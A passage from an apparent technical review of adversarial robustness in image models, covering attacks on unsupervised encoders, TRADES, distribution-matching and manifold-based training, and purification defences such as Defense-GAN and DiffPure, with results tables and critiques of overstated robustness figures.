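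Luo and colleagues describe this as the first time such a method beat supervised adversarial training. It beat a basic version of supervised adversarial training by 0.23 points, but the supervised ResNet-18 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with CutMix is nearly six points more robust. On CIFAR-100, the method from Luo and colleagues is still behind the basic supervised version, with 20.05% against 23.27%.

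### Measuring damage without labels

People may use an encoder for tasks that nobody had in mind when it was trained, so an attack can't be judged only by whether it causes wrong labels. In *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) attack the features directly. One version uses PGD to push an image's features as far as possible from where they started, and another pushes them towards the features of a chosen image. They judge how large a shift is by comparing it with the distances between clean images.

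The table gives four of their measures for MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder, before and after ten passes of adversarial fine-tuning with the contrastive loss. The first row uses a 50-step attack at an L-infinity budget of 0.05, about 13/255.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clean pairs closer together than an attacked image and its original (median) | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Breakaway risk: chance that an attacked image is closer to a random other image than to its original | 0.254% | 0.000% |
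| Share of attacked images whose nearest clean image is their own original | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk: chance that, if two images are each attacked towards the other, the second gets closer to the first's original features than the first remains | 91.8% | 0.0% |

All seven encoders without adversarial training, one of them supervised, scored 99.9% on the first measure. Overlap risk ranged from 34% to 93%, and no encoder was best on every measure. Fine-tuning cut the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features from 67% to 57%.

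The first two rows show that, before fine-tuning, an attacked image was farther from its original than almost any two clean images are from each other, yet almost every other image was even farther from the attacked image. This suggests that the attack pushed the features well outside the region that clean images occupy. The attack could also have made the feature vectors much longer, which would increase the distances because they are not adjusted for length. These measures need no density estimate, so they avoid most of the problems of estimating a KL divergence, but they don't show whether a later classifier will make a mistake.

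Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested that separately. Their attacker knew a public encoder but not the private classifier built on it, and pushed the features of cat images towards those of dog images and vice versa. With 50 steps, the attack fooled the classifier 76% of the time before adversarial fine-tuning and 72% to 76% afterwards, depending on the fine-tuning method. The fine-tuning behind the large improvements in the table therefore gave little protection against a long attack, although a person could then notice distortions in the attacked images.

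### Protecting an encoder without retraining it

When many applications share one encoder, a single perturbation can cause errors in all of them, because they all use the same altered features. An application is unaffected only if its classifier is insensitive to the directions in which the features moved. CLIP is an obvious target. It learns from captions instead of altered copies of images, but Su and Balogh's attacks showed that this has not made it robust.

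Adversarially training only the last layer doesn't work well. When Xing and colleagues trained a new last layer this way on an ordinary encoder, robust accuracy rose to just 10.9% and clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 47.7%. Adversarially training the encoder works much better, but they say it takes about 20 hours for a small CIFAR-10 network, compared with one hour for ordinary training. It may take too much compute for a large pretrained encoder, so some researchers leave the encoder alone and change its inputs or outputs. Su and Balogh, for example, correct CLIP's features at test time, though adaptive attacks overcame most of the correction.

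Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, put a small auto-encoder in front of a frozen ViT-MAE, a network trained to fill in missing patches of images. The auto-encoder compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, and ViT-MAE receives only the rebuilt image. They train the auto-encoder to rebuild images accurately and use an adversarial contrastive loss to keep the codes of clean and attacked images close together.

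Their theorem bounds the harm that an attack does to a classifier by the contrastive loss $L_{\mathrm{con}}$:

$$\text{loss under attack} - \text{clean loss} \;\leq\; M_C\sqrt{2-2\tau\big(\ln(M+1)-L_{\mathrm{con}}\big)} .$$

$M$ is the number of negatives, and $M_C$ is the most that the classifier's loss can change per unit of movement in the code. The square root is essentially the distance that an attack moves the code, so the theorem implies that a small movement does little harm when $M_C$ is small. But in the actual defence, the classifier receives the code through the decoder and the frozen network. $M_C$ then has to include that network's sensitivity to changes in its input, which is the original problem, so the bound may be too loose to be useful.

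On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defence raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 1.19% to 40.31% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.56% to 79.31%. Liu and colleagues also report 66.05% under AutoAttack, but that can't be a good estimate of robustness, because AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and should find at least about as many errors as PGD does. On photographs of house numbers, an auto-encoder with no adversarial training appeared to keep 93% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, then 68% under 20. Both results suggest that the auto-encoder obstructs the attacks' gradients. Even 40.31% may be too high, since accuracy was 47.99% with 10 steps and was still falling as the attack got longer.

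## Defences that use the manifold or the divergence directly

If attacks succeed because they push images off the data manifold, a defence can train the network so that its outputs or features hardly change when an image leaves the manifold, train it on attacks both along and off the manifold, or move each image back to the manifold before classifying it. Some of the training methods have held up well under strong attacks. Methods that correct the image at test time usually perform well in the papers that introduce them, but much worse against attacks designed for them.

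### A penalty on pairs of outputs

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that computes a KL divergence for each image. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

$R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary, where an attacker can flip the answer. The training loss has a term for each part:

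$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big) .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, CE is the cross-entropy (the ordinary classification loss), and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With two classes, a perturbation that lowers the first class's probability from 90% to 60% gives a penalty of 0.23 nats, and one that lowers it to 10% gives 1.76 nats. The penalty doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

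TRADES finds $\delta$ with PGD, starting from a tiny random displacement from the clean image. At the clean image itself, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and PGD couldn't move from there.

On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6%, but cut its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with an example in which labels alternate in stripes as wide as the perturbation budget. The best classifier for clean data then has a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%. But every successful attack on the first classifier also changes the true label, so the example has little bearing on adversarial examples in the usual sense.

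A larger network with $\beta = 6$ kept 56.61% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.04% for ordinary adversarial training. By the formula above, the boundary error fell from about 40% to 28%, while the natural error rose from 12.7% to 15.1%.

The gain depends on searching for the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on a copy with random Gaussian noise added. Its accuracy under the same attack was 0.15%.

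Most of the robustness originally reported for TRADES remains under AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) measured 53.9% accuracy for a TRADES network under this attack on 1,000 test images, less than three points below the original figure.

Some training runs fail, however. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. One network had 24.4% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, which is a normal gap. Another had 28.7% and 10.4%. An attack that uses no gradients did far more damage to the second network than PGD did, so its high accuracy under PGD came from obstructed gradients rather than robustness.

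Training reduces the KL penalty only at the perturbations that PGD finds, so a network can lower the penalty by responding less to perturbations or by making the harmful ones harder to find. With $\beta = 3$ and batches of 256 images, seven of ten runs failed in the second way, and with $\beta = 6$ none did. Some runs recovered without intervention. Li and colleagues recommend monitoring how well the attack converges and adding Gaussian noise to the images when the attack starts to fail.

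### A penalty on pairs of features

Manifold Adversarial Training extends the penalty to feature space. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind TRADES) give each class $j$ a centre $\mu_j$ and a covariance $\Sigma_j$ in the last hidden layer, and describe an image's features by a mixture of the resulting Gaussians. In outline, the loss is

$$-\ln p(y\mid x) + \lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{outputs}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{mixtures}}\big] - \lambda_2 \ln \mathcal{N}\big(\phi(x);\mu_y,\Sigma_y\big) .$$

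Both divergences compare an image with its perturbed copy. The last term pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. It is unclear from the paper how the two mixtures differ, since both images share the same class centres and covariances. Only the position of their features relative to those centres changes.

The method finds the perturbation from the curvature of the divergence. For a small $\delta$, the divergence is approximately proportional to $\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the divergence's second derivatives at the clean image. The worst direction is the one in which this curvature is largest, and one step of a standard iterative method gives a rough estimate of it.

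Manifold Adversarial Training reduced the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 6.76% to 4.40%. A similar penalty on outputs alone reduced it to 5.81%. The evidence on robustness is much weaker, because Zhang and colleagues tested only two one-step attacks, neither of which rules out obstructed gradients.

The perturbations also turned some digits into others, such as a 3 into an 8. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that their attacks follow the manifold. But if the true label changes, the penalty trains the network to give the same output for two different digits.

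### Matching whole distributions

Qian and colleagues' method, Adversarial Training with Latent Distribution (ATLD), compares all the perturbed features with all the clean ones. It uses an $f$-divergence, a family of measures of the form

$$D_f(P\|Q) = \int q(z)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right) dz ,$$

which includes KL divergence when $f(t) = t\ln t$. Let $Q_\theta$ be the distribution of clean features in a network with weights $\theta$, and $P_\theta$ a distribution that perturbations within the budget can produce. Qian and colleagues train the network to minimise

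$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{classification loss on perturbed images}\big] + D_f(P_\theta^*\|Q_\theta), \qquad P_\theta^* = \arg\max_{P_\theta} D_f(P_\theta\|Q_\theta) .$$

In practice, a discriminator estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The perturbations move images in the direction that makes the discriminator more certain that they are perturbed. The network then learns to classify these images correctly and to give them features that resemble those of clean images.

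Qian and colleagues think that perturbations distort the data manifold when they all point towards the decision boundary, so they choose perturbations without using labels. They concede that two distributions can differ even when the discriminator can't tell them apart. To make this less likely, they also train the discriminator to predict each image's class.

#### What distribution matching misses

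If every perturbed image keeps the features of its original, the two distributions are identical. But they can also be identical when every image has moved, as in the earlier example where an attack swaps two classes. A penalty on pairs detects the swap easily, because the KL divergence between the ideal classifier's outputs before and after the swap is about 8 nats for an image at the centre of its class.

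ATLD's classification loss would penalise a perturbation that gave a cat image the features of an ordinary dog. But the search doesn't favour such perturbations, because the discriminator would classify the result as clean. The network may therefore get little training on attacks that change its answer while leaving its features ordinary. Training the discriminator to recognise classes doesn't fix this, since the search uses only its prediction of whether an image is perturbed.

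At test time, ATLD also corrects each image with one gradient step that makes the discriminator less likely to classify it as perturbed. With this correction, Qian and colleagues report accuracy on CIFAR-10 of about 70.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and about 80% under their own joint attacks on the classifier and discriminator. An attacker who knows more about a defence can do at least as well, so the higher figure suggests that the joint attacks were too weak.

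Croce and colleagues tested a version with a reported robust accuracy of 65.07%. They let gradients flow through the correction step and attacked the whole defence, which cut accuracy to 12.6%. Without the correction, the network's accuracy was 7.7%. The training may also have obstructed gradients, as in the failed TRADES runs, so this doesn't prove that the divergence was the wrong thing to minimise.

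### Training on both sides of the manifold

Dual Manifold Adversarial Training attacks each training image in two ways: by changing its pixels, and by changing the latent code that generates it. For a generator $g$ and an image $g(w)$, the loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\epsilon} L\big(g(w)+\delta,\,y\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\leq\eta} L\big(g(w+\lambda),\,y\big) .$$

To test it, Lin, Lau and colleagues trained a generator on 69,480 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes (*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, 2020). They searched for the latent code that best reproduced each photograph, then used the generated images as their dataset, so every image lay exactly on the generator's manifold. The table gives accuracy under 50-step attacks, with a pixel budget of 4/255 and a latent budget of 0.02.

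| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

The first two rows match Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet figures exactly, so the two papers almost certainly report the same experiment. They shouldn't count as separate evidence that training against one kind of attack gives little protection against the other. Training on latent attacks improved accuracy on clean images, as Stutz and colleagues found with simpler images. The earlier doubts about attacks through learned generators also apply to the last column.

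Training on both attacks lowered accuracy under pixel attack by about one point compared with training on pixels alone, but it helped against attacks that neither network had been trained on. Accuracy under an attack that adds artificial fog rose from 19.8% to 31.8%. Under an L2 pixel attack, it rose from 42.0% to 51.4%, although training on five-step latent attacks alone gave only 5.9%. A strict separation between on-manifold and off-manifold errors doesn't explain that gain. The latent attacks may train the network to use larger shapes, which are harder for L2 attacks to disturb.

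The benefits largely carried over to the original photographs, which don't lie exactly on the generator's manifold. Accuracy on these photographs was 74.7% without an attack and 34.6% under the pixel attack, compared with 71.1% and 37.3% for training on pixel attacks alone. Lin and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies may be somewhat too high, although the trained network has no correction step that could obstruct an attack's gradients.

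### Moving images back with a generator

Purification leaves the classifier alone and changes its input. Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues proposed in 2018, searches for the latent code whose generated image is closest to the input:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|^2 .$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. If the generator produced all natural images and nothing else, this substitution would remove any part of a perturbation that leads off the manifold.

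Defense-GAN did badly even on handwritten digits. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which also defeated PixelDefend, cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%, according to Zhang and colleagues' TRADES paper.

A generator used to purify inputs can fail in two ways, even if the classifier is perfect on natural images. It may reproduce the perturbation, or it may produce images that belong to no class. The second failure arises because a standard generator is a continuous function of a connected latent space, so the set of images it can produce is also connected. If the classes lie on separate surfaces, as Brown and colleagues' experiments suggest, a generator that covers them all must also produce images in the gaps between them.

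Suppose natural cats sit at −1 on a line and natural dogs at +1. A perfect purifier would move an input at −0.4 back to −1. But if a single generator's outputs form a connected set that includes both classes, it can also produce −0.4, so the closest output is the input itself and the purifier corrects nothing. Using a separate generator for each class avoids this problem, but the purifier must then classify the input to choose a generator, and an attacker can target that classification.

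*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of purifier on photographs of faces. The classifier had to tell whether a person was wearing glasses, and the attacker had an L-infinity budget of 16/255.

| Purifier | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Variational auto-encoder | 99.43% | 0.00% |
| GAN, code found by search | 97.76% | 10.80% |
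| GAN, code from an encoder, then search | 99.37% | 26.37% |
| GAN, code from an encoder only | 93.95% | 75.00% |
| Diffusion model | 93.77% | 90.63% |

The three purifiers that preserved clean accuracy best gave the least protection. A purifier that reproduces an image's fine detail probably reproduces much of the perturbation too. The attack method may also partly explain this result, because it computes gradients as if the purified image were a copy of the input, and that approximation is most accurate for the purifiers that change the image least.

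### Corrections that attackers can steer

Croce and colleagues examined nine defences that adapt to each input at test time, including ATLD. They attacked most of them as a whole, and in some cases reused perturbations computed on the underlying network. They approximated the gradient through a correction when they couldn't compute it, and averaged gradients over many runs when a defence was random. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for four more of the defences.

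| How the defence corrects the image | Reported | Croce and colleagues | Network without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, then removes it with a learned model of the data | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Makes a discriminator less likely to call it attacked | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Makes the network's outputs agree on two altered copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Lowers a contrastive loss | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

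No defence built on an already robust network made it more robust, and several made it less robust. A correction step gives the attacker another component to exploit. For example, the attacker can choose a perturbation that makes the discriminator move the image towards the wrong class.

Another of the nine defences learns a low-dimensional surface from clean activations at each layer, then moves a new image's activations closer to that surface. Croce and colleagues' copy of this defence had 34.5% accuracy against attacks that ignored this adjustment, at a budget of only 2/255. When they included the adjustment in the attack, accuracy fell to 5.6%. Features can therefore lead to the wrong answer even after a defence has moved them towards the clean surface.

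The most successful correction in the table adds noise and then removes it. Its reported robust accuracy of 69.71% came from an attack that treated the purification as if it did nothing. When Croce and colleagues computed the gradients through all the denoising steps and averaged them over 200 random runs, the accuracy fell to 33.7%. That is well below what TRADES achieves, but it shows that removing noise can offer some protection to a network that has none of its own.

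### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, the method that Nie and colleagues propose, applies the same idea with a full diffusion model. It adds Gaussian noise to the input $x_a$, which may or may not be an attacked image:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\xi, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I) .$$

The time $t^*$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small random steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues use $t^* = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10. With the standard noise schedule, this is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 to pixel values between 0 and 1. This noise is about five times as long as the largest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows.

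The diffusion model was trained on noisy images, so adding noise moves the input into a region the model has learned. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that if $t^*$ is too small, the perturbation survives the noise, and if it is too large, the noise removes the content of the picture.

#### The KL theorem

Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noise has been added up to time $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked images. Nie and colleagues prove that

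$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|q_t) \leq 0 ,$$

with equality only if the two distributions are the same. This is closely related to the data-processing inequality: the same random process acts on both sets of images, so it can't make them easier to tell apart. Even if the divergence is infinite at the start, as it can be for thin manifolds, any amount of this noise makes it finite.

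The theorem doesn't give the size of the divergence at $t^*$. For a single image and the largest perturbation at 8/255, the clean and attacked versions are still about 52 nats apart after noise is added at the level used on CIFAR-10. Someone who knew the original image and the perturbation could still tell the two noisy versions apart almost perfectly. The protection must therefore come from how the diffusion model processes the perturbation, since the noise hasn't erased it.

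A purified image can have the wrong label even when the divergence is small. With enough noise, clean and attacked images become the same static and the divergence reaches zero, but the diffusion model then produces a random natural image unrelated to the input.

The conflict appears well before that point. Suppose natural images of two equally common classes lie at −1 and +1 along one direction, and an attacker moves an image from +1 to 0.5. Given a noisy input, an ideal diffusion model returns each natural image with the probability that the input came from that image.

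| Standard deviation of the noise | KL between noisy clean and noisy attacked images of the class | Chance of recovering the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.1 nats | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 nats | 82% |
| 2 | 0.03 nats | 55% |

The divergence falls by a factor of 100 while the chance of recovering the right class drops almost to that of a coin toss.

#### Which perturbations denoising removes

The ideal diffusion model also shows what purification can do well. Given a noisy image $v$, and ignoring the rescaling by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, it returns a natural image $x_0$ with probability proportional to

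$$p(x_0)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v-x_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) .$$

If all natural images lie in one flat subspace, the squared distance from an input to a natural image splits into a part within the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is the same for every natural image, so it cancels when they are compared. An ideal purifier therefore removes the perpendicular part of an attack completely at any noise level.

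Purification doesn't remove a perturbation that points from one class towards another, like the one in the table. If networks rely on faint patterns that separate the classes, an attack that alters those patterns can survive purification. In that case, how much survives depends on the size of those differences between classes relative to the noise.

Nie and colleagues also bound the L2 distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is smallest at $t^* = 0$, where there is no purification and the distance is the L2 size of the adversarial perturbation. At $t^* = 0.1$ the bound is at least 13 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is enough to change every value by about 60 out of 255 brightness steps. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that purification preserves the label, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

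#### The record under attack

DiffPure had 89.02% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set without an attack, and 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on a random sample of 512 test images. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, the best other network with the same architecture and no extra data had 65.24% under AutoAttack. DiffPure also did well against other kinds of attack, because it isn't trained for a particular one. In a separate test with a ResNet-50, it had 70.9% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1, compared with 19.2% for a network adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks.

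Nie and colleagues attacked the whole defence. Storing every denoising step to compute the gradient would use too much memory, so they solved a second equation backwards through the process instead, and averaged the gradient over 20 random runs. This gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors along the way are small.

When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. The KL theorem concerns only the noise added before denoising, so it can't account for this gap. They attribute it to the protection that randomness gives in randomised smoothing. But randomness also makes gradients noisier, so some of the 31-point gap may come from a weaker attack on the random version.

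The later paper *DiffAttack* (2023) supports that suspicion. It attributes the failure of general attack methods against diffusion purification to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. It introduces an attack designed to overcome these problems and reports success against these defences. The 70.64% is therefore best treated as a loose upper bound.

DiffPure classifies a single random result, so it lacks the guarantee that randomised smoothing gets from a majority vote. Even with a vote, the guarantee would cover only some of the attacks that DiffPure is meant to stop. With noise of 0.17 and 100,000 unanimous votes, the certified L2 radius is about 0.65, but a budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74.
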